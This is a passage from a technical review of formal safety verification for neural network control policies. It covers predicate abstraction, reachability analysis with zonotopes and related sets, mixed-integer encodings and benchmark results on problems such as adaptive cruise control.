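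Crab alone verified no starts on any of the three maps, with either kind of proof, even with polyhedra instead of Boxes. The table shows how many starts the combined analysis verified for well-trained networks, counting only starts from which the vehicle certainly reaches a goal. In the first three rows, the environment noise is off within three cells of an obstacle. Times are for all the starts on a map, in hours, minutes and seconds, on a machine with 48 processor cores.

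| Map | Noise | Verified starts, DeepSymbol | Time | Verified starts, ERAN | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| barto-small | environment | 216 | 1:20:34 | 214 | 0:43:21 |
| barto-big | environment | 455 | 3:52:38 | 459 | 3:26:17 |
| ring | environment | 499 | 2:58:17 | 485 | 4:38:03 |
| barto-small | network | 170 | 1:26:09 | 181 | 0:45:37 |
| barto-big | network | 109 | 2:52:50 | 131 | 2:59:48 |
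| ring | network | 195 | 2:01:18 | 203 | 3:21:32 |

The maps have roughly 230, 550 and 690 open cells, each a possible start. Under environment noise, the analysis therefore verified more than 90% of the starts on barto-small, more than 80% on barto-big and more than 70% on ring. Under network noise, the share on barto-big fell to between 20% and 25%. For the remaining starts, the analysis does not distinguish real failures from false alarms.

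Neither network analyser is clearly better. ERAN verified slightly more starts than DeepSymbol under network noise. It took about half as long on the smallest map but over an hour longer on the ring. On the ring with environment noise, ERAN proved only crash avoidance for another 71 starts, compared with 6 for DeepSymbol. Christakis and colleagues suggest running several analysers in parallel and taking the first answer or combining all the proofs.

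The analysis verified fewer starts when the networks were less well trained, with one exception. On barto-big, it proved crash avoidance alone more often for a poorly trained network than for a moderately trained one. Christakis and colleagues suspect this is because training penalised crashes more heavily than getting stuck, so a network early in its training might have learned to avoid obstacles but not yet to reach the goal.

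### What Racetrack leaves out

These proofs concern crashes and goals. The speed limit that Christakis and colleagues used to motivate their method does not appear in the experiments.

The program represents the vehicle's position, velocity and acceleration as whole numbers, because Crab and most similar tools have difficulty with the floating-point numbers that real control software uses. The network computes with floating-point numbers, so conversion code connects it to the program. A car's speed can take any value in a range, so rounding it to whole numbers would create a different system, which may be safe when the original is not.

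The analysis also treats each starting cell separately. For the well-trained networks in the table, analysing one start took between 8 and 19 minutes on average, depending on the map, the noise and the network analyser. For a moderately trained network on barto-small, the average was 28 minutes, rising to 1 hour 47 minutes when the program also simulated three moves ahead. A proof for one start does not apply to its neighbours. Some cells without a proof are surrounded by verified ones, perhaps because vehicles from neighbouring cells never enter them, or enter them only at a harmless velocity. The cruise-control benchmark has infinitely many starts, so they would have to be analysed together, which would make the sets in the analysis larger from the beginning.

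All the guarantees cover only the first 50 steps. A fixpoint can cover a loop of any length, as in the worked example, but the experiments did not test whether the method finds one for an unlimited Racetrack run. The time limit is part of the property when the vehicle must reach a goal, but not when it only has to avoid crashing.

Racetrack is also an easier test than the huge number of possible runs suggests. Different runs often lead to the same state, and a search that remembers the states it has visited needs to examine each one only once. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann later left Racetrack out of their tests because such a search handles it easily. The experiments therefore show that combining the two analyses is far more precise than analysing the program alone, but not that it can verify a system that simpler methods can't.

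### Predicate abstraction for network policies

Jörg Hoffmann, one of Christakis's co-authors, took another approach with colleagues at Saarland University. Their paper, *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022), covers networks that repeatedly choose one action from a fixed list, in systems whose variables are whole numbers within fixed ranges. The analysis uses predicates, which are conditions such as "x is at least y", instead of boxes. States that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state, so ten predicates give at most 1,024 abstract states.

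The analysis then draws an arrow from abstract state A to abstract state B if, in at least one real state in A, the network chooses an action that leads into B. If no chain of arrows leads from the starting states to an unsafe state, the network is safe in this system for runs of any length.

For a small example without the network, let x and y be whole numbers from 0 to 5, with the single predicate "x is at least y". One action subtracts 1 from x and is allowed only when x is at least y. This action can make the predicate false, for instance from x = 1 and y = 1, so there is an arrow from "true" to "false". An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions, can find such examples. The analysis includes the network by adding the network's weights and ReLU units as further conditions and requiring the output for the chosen action to be larger than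 all the others.

The solver looks for a single state that meets all the conditions at once, so it preserves the correlation between the network's input and output within one step. In the worked example, the single predicate "the speed is at most 30 m/s" would be enough. From speeds of at most 30, the highest next speed is 29, so no arrow leads to the unsafe states. Plain intervals could not confirm this step. These tools cannot handle the worked example itself, because its speeds are not whole numbers and its network returns an acceleration instead of choosing from a list.

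Checks of single decisions, which *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls "step-wise", do not account for what happens after each decision. Predicate abstraction accounts for these consequences by linking many such checks into a graph.

This method requires many solver calls, each of which contains the whole network. Vinzent and colleagues sped it up by first letting the variables take fractional values, which allowed them to use Marabou, a solver specialised in ReLU networks. If Marabou finds no solution among fractions, there is none among whole numbers, so the analysis can leave out the arrow without a slower exact check. In their experiments, the method was impractical without such shortcuts.

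### Finding the predicates automatically

In the 2022 version, a person had to supply the predicates. Choosing them was difficult because with too few, each abstract state covers so many real states that the solver calls become slow, and with too many, the number of abstract states grows so large that the method is also slow. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticised the method for needing predicates chosen by hand, access to the network's weights and a formal model of the surroundings.

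By the time the review appeared, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann had automated this step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023). Their tool starts without any predicates, looks for a chain of arrows from a start state to an unsafe state, and checks whether a real run follows any chain it finds. If one does, the network is unsafe. Otherwise the chain is a false alarm, and the tool adds predicates that rule it out and tries again.

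A chain can be a false alarm because the system doesn't allow the moves, or because the network would not select them. The tool handles the second case with a technique called witness splitting. Suppose an abstract state contains all speeds from 20 to 30 m/s, and the chain continues from it with "accelerate". The run being checked arrives at 29 m/s, where the network brakes. The "accelerate" arrow exists only because the network accelerates at 22 m/s. The tool adds the predicate "the speed is above 22", which separates the two speeds. Repeating this gradually locates where the network's choice changes, like the cut at 28 m/s in the worked example. Each round separates some states that were previously grouped together, and the number of states is finite, so the search always ends with a correct answer if it has enough time and memory.

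Vinzent and colleagues tested the tool on 27 combinations of planning problem and network, in which the network has to stack blocks, slide numbered tiles or transport packages across a bridge. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. Within 12 hours per case, the best version of the tool proved 14 networks safe, found 6 unsafe and left 7 cases undecided. The quickest safety proof took 9 seconds and the slowest nearly 12 hours. They also translated the problems for nuXmv, a general-purpose verification tool, which found violations faster in some cases but proved no network safe.

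### Probabilities, and the state of the method in 2026

The 2023 method assumes the worst about chance events, so it counts a network as unsafe if any sequence of them could lead to an unsafe state, however unlikely that sequence is. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to systems with known probabilities. Its tool calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, again without a time limit. Where the model allows several possibilities without giving their probabilities, the tool assumes the worst case.

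False alarms are harder to recognise in this setting. The probability of a single chain of arrows may not exceed the permitted risk, so the tool has to collect many chains and add up their probabilities. It must then check whether all of them are possible from one real starting state. Several chains may begin in the same abstract state but require different real starting states, in which case their probabilities can't be added.

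The tool finished 16 of 32 test cases, meaning it narrowed the probability of reaching an unsafe state to a range at most five percentage points wide. That probability was at least 95% in ten of the finished cases, and even in the safest case it was between 17% and 19%. Vinzent and colleagues had changed the problems so that random events could cause failures, for example by letting blocks fall onto the table. The tool can therefore measure how unsafe a network is, but it has not yet certified one with a very small risk. The general-purpose tools that the researchers tried for comparison solved only one of the cases.

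Some of the networks could choose only among actions that are possible in the current state, a common restriction that makes them easier to train. It also made the analysis harder, and the tool failed to finish 9 of the 13 cases with this restriction.

A 2024 paper listed on dblp's bibliography page *Marcel Vinzent* also applies predicate abstraction to decision-making systems built from collections of decision trees instead of neural networks. The page also lists a 2025 paper on finding safety violations by testing rather than by proof.

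As of 2026, the networks in this line of work still have two hidden layers of at most 64 units each, and the variables are whole numbers. Vinzent and colleagues call continuous variables an important next step. A car's speed and distance are continuous, and most proofs about them so far have come from tools that start from the equations of motion instead of a program.

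## Following the set of reachable speeds and distances step by step

Equations of motion describe a car at every moment, including between sensor readings. Reachability analysis uses them to compute the reachable set, which is all the states the car and its controller can be in at a given time, from any allowed starting state. No general method computes this set exactly when the equations are nonlinear, so the tools compute a larger set that contains it.

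### One control period at a time

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, set out the calculation as a loop with one pass per control period. Other tools follow much the same pattern:

1. Bound the network's output over the current set of states.
2. Combine the states and the commands into one set, keeping as much as possible of the information about which command belongs to which state.
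3. Carry this set through one control period with the equations of motion, holding each command constant.
4. Check the result against the unsafe states.
5. Discard the old commands and start the next pass from the states at the end of the period.

For the third step, the tools treat the command as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. The car and its command then form an ordinary system of differential equations, which existing reachability methods could already handle. These methods return one set for the end of the period and another for every moment within it. The check needs both because a car could break a limit between two sensor readings and be back within it by the next.

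If no set touches the unsafe states, no drive from the allowed starts reaches them during the period that the analysis covers. If a set does touch them, this may be a false alarm.

### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

The first step in the loop is an open-loop problem, and many tools solve it with linear bound propagation, which encloses the network's output between two linear functions of its input. Consider one ReLU unit whose sum x lies between l and u, and whose output is y = max(0, x). Only an unstable unit, with l below 0 and u above it, needs an approximation. Its output satisfies three conditions:

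y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The first two hold because the larger of two numbers is at least as large as each of them. The right-hand side of the third is the straight line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph, where x = l gives 0 and x = u gives u. The graph is flat and then bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. The three lines form a triangle that contains the graph.

In the worked example, the trouble with intervals began between steps 3 and 4, when the speed v lies between 6 and 26 m/s. The unit's sum is v − 24, so l = −18 and u = 2. The network returns the acceleration 2 − 0.5y, so an upper bound on the acceleration needs a lower bound on y. With "y ≥ x", the acceleration is at most 2 − 0.5(v − 24), or 14 − 0.5v. Adding the current speed gives

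new speed ≤ v + 14 − 0.5v = 0.5v + 14

At v = 26 this is 27 m/s, the true maximum, whereas intervals gave 28. The bound is tighter because the acceleration is now a formula in v, so the falling acceleration offsets the rising speed. This improvement requires adding the speed to the formula itself.

With "y ≥ 0" instead, the acceleration is at most 2 and the new speed is again at most 28. Li and colleagues allow any lower line y ≥ αx with a slope α from 0 to 1, and in this example the new speed is then at most 28 − α. The best slope depends on the network and the question, and some verifiers search for it by gradient descent.

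The third condition, here y ≤ 0.1(v − 6), gives the lower end of the range. The new speed is at least 0.95v + 2.3, which is 8 m/s at v = 6. This minimum is also exact, whereas intervals gave 7 m/s. Repeating the calculation gives upper bounds of 27.5 and 27.75 m/s for the next two steps, which equal the real maximum speeds. Linear bounds also pass the one-step test that intervals failed. Speeds from 0 to 30 m/s lead to speeds from 2 to 29 m/s, which proves the 30 m/s limit for drives of any length.

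### From one unit to a whole network

With more units, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. For an upper bound, it replaces a unit that has a positive coefficient with the unit's upper line, and a unit that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. The two-unit network from the first section shows how this works:

y = −max(0, 2x₁) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), with x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1

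The second unit's sum lies between −2 and 1, so its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3. The first unit's lower line is 2αx₁. Therefore

y ≤ −2αx₁ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3

The best slope, α = 1/6, makes the two terms in x₁ cancel and gives an upper bound of 2/3 on y. A slope of 0 gives a bound of 1, the same as with intervals, and a slope of 1 gives 7/3. The true maximum is 0, so even the best slope leaves a false alarm about positive accelerations. A verifier can remove this false alarm by splitting the problem into cases, as branch-and-bound solvers do.

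In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. For each line, it needs the range of that unit's sum, which it gets by running the same procedure on the earlier layers. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as one gradient calculation in training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces of the input range at once. They also give linear bounds for products and sines, so if the plant moves in discrete steps, the verifier can bound the network and the plant as a single formula.

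### The wrapping effect

The state of a car that follows another consists of several numbers, and storing them as a box, with a separate range for each number, causes error even without a neural network.

In a simplified loop, e is the error in the gap to the car ahead, in metres, and r is the relative speed in m/s, positive when the gap is growing. Each second, e changes to e + r, and the controller sets the new r to minus the old e. A car that starts at (e, r) = (1, 0) passes through (1, −1), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1), and returns to (1, 0) after six seconds. All other states also repeat after six seconds, so the errors never build up.

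Now suppose e and r both start anywhere between −1 and 1, and the analysis stores a box after each second. The first box has e between −2 and 2 and r between −1 and 1. The next has e between −3 and 3 and r between −2 and 2. After six seconds, the box includes gap errors of up to 21 m and relative speeds of up to 13 m/s, although every car has returned to its initial gap error and relative speed.

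Each box is the smallest one that contains the result of the step before. But one step turns a box into a slanted parallelogram, and the corners of the box around it include speeds and distances that no car can reach together. The next step carries those corners forward and adds more, an accumulation called the wrapping effect. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) describes the same build-up when sets pass back and forth between a plant analyser and a network analyser, because each conversion loses some correlation.

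### Sets that preserve more correlation

The usual remedy is to store a more flexible shape than a box. The main options differ in which correlations they can express:

| Kind of set | Description | Correlation it can express | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box of intervals | A separate range for each number | None | Most exposed to wrapping |
| Zonotope | A centre plus several arrows, each multiplied by a factor from −1 to 1 | Linear | Coarse at unstable ReLU units |
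| Star set | A centre plus arrows, with linear conditions on the factors | Linear, including the full triangle around a ReLU | Finding a range means solving an optimisation problem |
| Polynomial zonotope | A centre plus arrows, multiplied by products and powers of the factors | Curved | The number of terms grows with each layer |
| Taylor model | A polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error | Curved | The error interval can grow quickly |

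A zonotope has no wrapping error in the six-second loop. Its two arrows start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), each step moves them exactly, and after six steps they are back where they began. At an unstable ReLU, however, a zonotope needs two parallel lines instead of a triangle. The upper line is the same as before, so the lower line is y ≥ ux/(u − l). In the worked example, this keeps the speed at step 4 below 27.9 m/s, barely better than the 28 m/s from intervals. By step 6 the bound is 30.7 m/s, which causes a false alarm.

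Star sets can use all three lines of the triangle, or they can avoid approximation by splitting the set in two at each unstable unit, with one part for "on" and one for "off". The number of parts may then grow at every control step. Hybrid zonotopes store the on/off choices inside a single set, but they have a similar problem. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the size of the exact set grows with the number of unstable units over all the time steps, so the method sets a limit and approximates beyond it.

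Polynomial zonotopes can approximate a ReLU with a parabola. Kochdumper and colleagues use the curve u(x − l)²/(u − l)², which is 0 at x = l and u at x = u, and add a band for the error. For a sum between −2 and 2, the band is 0.5 high, half the height of the band between a zonotope's parallel lines. In the worked example, where the sum runs from −18 to 2, the band is only slightly lower than the zonotope's, at 1.62 compared with 1.8. The parabola works best when l and u are about equally far from zero. More important for a control loop, the set of states and the set of commands share the same factors, so the analysis keeps much of the information about which command belongs to which state.

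Kochdumper and colleagues' method took 2 seconds on a version of the cruise-control problem with smooth units instead of ReLUs. POLAR and Verisig 2.0, which enclose the network with Taylor models, took 312 and 1,512 seconds, but the comparison is rough because those times come from the tools' own publications. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the growth of the error intervals in Taylor models.

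Taylor models suit the equations of motion because a tool can write the car's movement as a polynomial in time and the starting state. JuliaReach, the tool that Schilling and colleagues extended, therefore uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. To convert a Taylor model to a zonotope, it keeps the linear part of the polynomial and puts a range around the rest. For instance, 0.6x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.7 becomes 2 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂, give or take 0.3, because the squared term lies between 0 and 0.6. After the network returns its commands, JuliaReach goes back to the original Taylor model and replaces only the commands. Schilling and colleagues report that this preserves most of the dependencies between control cycles.

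More recent methods combine Taylor models with linear bound propagation. CROWN-Reach, from the group behind the α,β-CROWN verifier, keeps the linear bounds on the network and the Taylor models of the plant as formulas, instead of ranges, when it combines them. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between linear bounds for the controller and Taylor models for the motion.

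### Emergency braking in 2019

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of the value of these correlations in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*. They trained an emergency-braking network in the driving simulator CARLA to stop a car in front of a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed, and the network returns a braking force every fifteenth of a second. A second network computes the acceleration from this force and the speed.

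The force depends on the speed, so the second network receives two correlated inputs. Analyses based on intervals or ordinary polyhedra lose this correlation when they combine the sets of forces and speeds, and their errors grew rapidly after only two control steps. Star sets keep the correlation because the force and the speed share the same factors. An exact analysis of 50 steps took 831 seconds. A faster version, which replaced the stars with a single box after every step, took 104 seconds, and its error was almost zero for the first 45 steps. So in this system, most of the error came from losing the correlation within a step, and boxes between steps were accurate enough.

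Tran and colleagues then looked for the highest speed from which they could prove the car safe. They raised the speed until the proof failed:

| Distance to the obstacle (m) | Highest speed with a proof (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 4 |
| 20 to 30 | 7 |
| 30 to 40 | 8 |
| 40 to 50 | 10 |
| 50 to 60 | 15 |
| 60 to 70 | 19 |
| 70 to 80 | 21 |
| 80 to 90 | 24 |
| 90 to 100 | 26 |

The brakes could stop the car in time from much higher speeds than these. The study's formula gives a stopping distance of v²/25 metres from speed v under full braking, so a car at 15 m/s could stop within 9 m. The proof for an obstacle 10 to 20 m away covers speeds only up to 4 m/s. The table doesn't show whether the network brakes too gently above that speed or the analysis is too imprecise to prove that the network brakes hard enough.

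The proofs cover 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds, and a car can take much longer to stop. In one simulated run from 25.6 m/s, a car took 8.5 seconds to stop and ended up 1.9 m from the obstacle. Tran and colleagues therefore required the time to collision at every step to be longer than the time needed to stop with full braking.

### The adaptive cruise control benchmark

The same study included the cruise-control problem that has since become a standard test. Two cars drive in the same lane, and both obey the equations of motion from the first section, in which the acceleration lags behind the command. At the start, both cars are driving steadily, and then the lead car brakes. The competition fixes these values:

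| | Lead car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position (m) | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Starting speed (m/s) | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Starting acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 |
| Commanded acceleration (m/s²) | −2 throughout | set by the network every 0.1 s |

The network's inputs for the driver's chosen speed and the time gap are fixed at 30 m/s and 1.4 s. The tools must prove that for five seconds the distance between the cars never falls below

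safe distance = 10 + 1.4·v

where v is the following car's speed. At 30 m/s this is 52 m. The property is stricter than "no crash", and it links distance to speed, so a tool that overestimates the speed also overestimates the distance the car needs.

In 2019, Tran and colleagues cut the lead car's starting positions into slices 2 m wide. For a network with five layers, they proved all ten slices safe, taking roughly 290 to 360 seconds per slice and about 51 minutes in total. For a network with ten layers, each slice took 29 to 64 minutes, and half the slices remained undecided. Random simulations of the undecided slices found no violation, so the researchers could not tell whether the network or the analysis was at fault. When the lead car started closer, at 65 to 70 m, simulations found violations for every network they tested, even though the networks braked.

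### Results in the 2026 competition

All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the cruise-control property for the whole start set within a few seconds. Sasaki and colleagues ran them on the same server. The table gives the tools' results for seven of the twelve problems, with "undecided" where a tool found neither a proof nor a violation and a dash where it reported no result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
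|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| Unicycle, a simple steered car | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | proved, 7.1 s | – |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4.1 s | violated, 0.03 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | undecided, 5.6 s | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s | – |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided, 9.5 s | – |
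| Spacecraft docking | undecided, 95 s | – | undecided, 7.5 s | – |
| Cart-pole | proved for a smaller start set, 227 s | undecided, 6.5 s | – | – |

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. immrax has the fastest time on cruise control. It tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each number in the state and encloses the network with linear bounds. But it solves a different problem, in which the network reacts continuously instead of giving a new command every 0.1 s as in the benchmark.

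Whether a controller acts continuously or at fixed intervals can reverse the verification result. The other three tools proved that the single pendulum's controller works when it acts every 0.05 s. With continuous control, immrax found a violation, and a simulation from one corner of the start set confirmed it. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems, so a proof for one control period does not automatically hold for a shorter one.

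The time needed to verify the same problem can vary greatly between tools. CORA proved the quadrotor property in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach cut the start set into 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it only for a start set one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions. The network's training also affects the time. CORA needed 412 seconds for one navigation network and 2.3 seconds for a more robustly trained one.

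### Where the tools fail

Spacecraft docking has simple, linear equations of motion, yet no tool has solved it. It is also the competition's closest relative of a speed limit. As a spacecraft approaches another, its speed must stay below a limit that falls with distance:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance

Speeds are in m/s and distances in metres, and the network gives a new command every second for 40 seconds. In CORA's simulations the spacecraft looks stable, but the computed reachable set grows uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the property being nonlinear, since both speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares.

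The start set also leaves almost no margin. The closest start is about 99 m away, where the limit is 0.403 m/s, and the highest starting speed is 0.396 m/s. An analysis therefore has less than 0.01 m/s to spare in the worst case, before the network has acted. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting velocities, their tool found a proof in about 7 seconds.

On the cart-pole problem, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the number of steps is a more likely cause. The controller acts every 0.02 s for ten seconds, so it takes 500 steps, compared with 50 in cruise control, and each step can add error. CORA's developers obtained a proof only after shrinking every starting range to 40% of its original width, which left less than 3% of the four-dimensional start set.

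The twelve problems are the same as in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), and Sasaki and colleagues found that the list of solved ones had hardly changed in a year. JuliaReach became much faster, and its time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. NNV, the star-set tool from the emergency-braking study, took part in 2025 but not in 2026. None of the networks has more than five hidden layers or a thousand units.

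### What a five-second guarantee is worth

The cruise-control proof covers only the listed starts and a lead car that brakes with a command of exactly −2 m/s². Within those limits, the property is surprisingly easy for the network to satisfy. In the worst start, the gap is 79 m, the lead car is driving at 32 m/s and the following car at 30.2 m/s. The lead car would travel about 139 m in five seconds, according to the equations of motion. A following car whose network always commanded zero acceleration would travel about 150 m in that time, leaving a gap of about 68 m, well above the required 52 m.

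So a controller that ignored the lead car would pass, and so would even one that commanded a steady acceleration of 0.5 m/s² towards it. If the lead car kept braking, the controller that ignored it would break the safe distance in less than seven seconds. The proof therefore shows that the network does not accelerate hard towards a braking car, but not that it brakes in time.

A longer horizon would test the network better, but each extra second requires ten more passes through the loop and lets the over-approximation grow further.

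A proof over a short horizon can cover an unlimited drive if all the states at the end of the horizon lie inside the start set, because the same proof then applies again from there. The benchmark does not meet this condition. After five seconds the lead car has slowed to about 23 m/s, far below the 32 to 32.2 m/s that the start set allows, so the proof does not cover anything after that.

The emergency-braking study suggests another use for a proof with a short horizon. If the car can still stop with full braking at every step the proof covers, a separate emergency brake can take over when the guarantee ends. The safety of the rest of the drive then depends on that brake, which needs its own proof.

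## Checking many control steps as one problem

The methods in the previous section store a new set after every control period, and each new set can lose correlations. An analysis can instead keep the equations of several steps together and solve them as one problem.

The wrapping example, in which the gap error e changes each second to e + r and the relative speed r to −e, shows the benefit. When both numbers start between −1 and 1, boxes allow gap errors of up to 3 m after two seconds. Putting the equations of the first second into those of the second gives

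e₂ = e₁ + r₁ = (e₀ + r₀) − e₀ = r₀

So the gap error is at most 1 m. The two e₀ terms cancel because both refer to the same starting value, and a box between the steps would lose that information. Researchers use "concrete reachability" for the method that computes a box after every step, and "symbolic reachability" for the method that solves several steps together.

### An on/off variable for each unit

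A neural network does not allow such simple substitution, because each ReLU follows one of two formulas. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use a standard solution, the mixed-integer linear program. It asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear conditions, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable unit with a sum x between l and u and an output y, the program adds a variable z, which is 0 if the unit is off and 1 if it is on:

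y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u·z

y ≤ x − l·(1 − z)

If z = 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0. If z = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. The conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

In the worked example, plain intervals first lost precision when the speed was between 6 and 26 m/s. Call this speed v₀. Two steps of the loop are then

v₁ = v₀ + 2 − 0.5y₀

v₂ = v₁ + 2 − 0.5y₁

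Here y₀ and y₁ are the unit's outputs in the two steps, for the sums v₀ − 24 and v₁ − 24. Each output has its own copy of the four conditions and its own on/off variable, z₀ or z₁. The program asks for the largest possible v₂:

| z₀ | z₁ | Speed after two steps | Values of v₀ in this case (m/s) | Largest v₂ (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | v₀ + 4 | 6 to 22 | 26 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5v₀ + 15 | 22 to 24 | 27 |
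| 1 | 1 | 0.25v₀ + 21 | 24 to 26 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 0 | – | none, since a car above 24 m/s stays above it | – |

Solving the steps jointly gives 27.5 m/s, the true maximum, whereas plain intervals gave 30. Solving each step exactly and storing an interval between steps would also have given 27.5, because the state is a single number and its possible values after each step form an interval. Joint solving is more precise only when the state consists of several numbers, such as the gap error and the relative speed.

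A solver rarely needs to list all the cases. It first lets each z take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the four conditions into the triangle from the previous section and leaves an ordinary linear problem. Here, solving that problem already gives a bound of 27.5. When the bound is too loose, the solver sets one z to 0 and then to 1, solves both halves, and discards any half that cannot improve on the best solution so far. This procedure is called branch-and-bound.

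The bounds l and u affect how much splitting the solver has to do. With the interval bounds 7 and 28 for v₁, the linear problem gives 9.9 m/s as the smallest v₂. With the exact bounds 8 and 27, it gives the true minimum of 10 m/s without a split.

### How the cases multiply

Each step adds an on/off variable for every unstable unit, and each variable doubles the number of possible cases. Better bounds leave fewer units unstable. In a test problem with a cart and a 300-unit network, linear bound propagation cut the number of unstable units from 126 to 53, but the running time fell by only about a tenth. The number of possible cases is therefore a poor guide to running time.

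Another remedy is to solve a long drive in blocks. For the unicycle problem, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues solved the 50 steps in five blocks of ten and stored a box only between blocks. This keeps the correlations within each block and loses them at four points instead of 49.

Li and colleagues give another reason why mixed-integer programs scale poorly: their solvers make little use of the parallel computing power of graphics processors.

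### Enclosing curved motion

A mixed-integer linear program accepts only linear conditions, but air drag depends on the square of the car's speed, and a steered car's position depends on its speed times the cosine of its heading. *OVERT* (2021) replaces such nonlinear formulas with piecewise-linear bounds.

For a function of one variable, the method splits the range wherever the curve switches between bending upwards and downwards. Where the curve bends upwards, straight lines between points on it (chords) lie above it and tangents lie below it. For v² between 20 and 30 m/s, the chord between the ends is 50v − 600 and the tangent at 25 is 50v − 625, so the true value lies in a band 25 units high. The benchmark multiplies v² by 0.0001, which shrinks the band to 0.0025 m/s² per second. Approximating air drag this way therefore adds almost no error to the cruise-control problem. Where a curve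 affects the result more, the method can use more and shorter lines. The bounds always contain the true motion, so the analysis stays sound.

OVERTVerify and OvertPoly, the tools built on this method, differ in how they treat formulas with several variables. OVERTVerify gives the solver bounds for each part of a formula and conditions that connect the parts. OvertPoly, by Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, combines the bounds before passing them to the solver, forming two surfaces made of flat pieces, one above the function and one below it. For speed times the cosine of heading, it divides a grid over speed and heading into triangles. Additional on/off variables encode which triangle contains the current state.

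Combining the bounds beforehand loses some precision but usually saves time. OvertPoly proved the cruise-control property in 12.3 seconds and OVERTVerify in 110.9, and their final sets differed in volume by about 2%. On a six-number aircraft problem, OVERTVerify took more than three hours when solving three steps jointly. OvertPoly took less than three hours even with 20 steps, but its sets were then several orders of magnitude larger than OVERTVerify's.

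OvertPoly proved the cruise-control property without joint steps. It computed a box after each of the 50 steps, which was precise enough for this property. Most of its speed came from leaving out irrelevant equations, since the next value of each state variable depends on only two or three of the others. Without this shortcut, the proof took 186 seconds.

### One graph for the car and the network

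CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, replaces the mixed-integer solver with the linear bound propagation used for networks. It writes all the control steps as one graph of calculations, in which the network and the equations of motion alternate. It then works as follows:

1. Enclose every curved part of the motion between two flat surfaces, and every unstable unit between two lines.
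2. Combine these bounds through the graph into a bound on the property.
3. If the bound proves the property, finish. If a real run violates the property, report it.
4. Otherwise split the problem in two and repeat the calculation for each part.

CLIPPER can split the starting states, as many network verifiers do, or a single unit. It can also split the state at an intermediate step, for example into drives below 28 m/s after two seconds and drives above. This tightens the bounds on both the network and the motion from that step on. In the worked example, splitting v₁ at 24 m/s also settles whether the unit is on in the second step, as splitting the unit would.

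CLIPPER chooses each split by using gradients to estimate how much each candidate would improve the bound. On the benchmarks it always split a state and never a unit, because most of the error came from the motion. In the unicycle's 500-unit network, only seven units were unstable in the first pass. With the same number of pieces, allowing splits at intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took 15 to 25% more time.

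CLIPPER uses concrete reachability by default. If the box at some step is too large to prove the property, CLIPPER switches to symbolic reachability, which bounds the state at that step with linear functions of the starting state and all the disturbances since. This preserves correlations across steps, but symbolic reachability still needs the boxes from the concrete pass, which supply the ranges for the bounds on the units and the motion. After a split at an intermediate step, CLIPPER must therefore restart the concrete pass from each half.

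### The discrete-time comparison

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on discrete-time versions of the competition's twelve problems. The table covers the eight problems whose properties hold. Times are in seconds, "undecided" includes crashes, and a dash means the tool does not support the problem.

| Problem | CLIPPER | immrax | OvertPoly | CORA | OVERTVerify | CROWN-Reach |
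|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 60.4 | 111.0 | undecided |
| Cart with a rotating actuator | 0.7 | 6.1 | 562 | 2.0 | 984 | undecided |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | undecided | 3,941 | 13.3 | 16,348 | undecided |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | 20.0 | – | undecided | – | 2.4 |
| Navigation, standard network | 865 | undecided | – | 265 | – | undecided |
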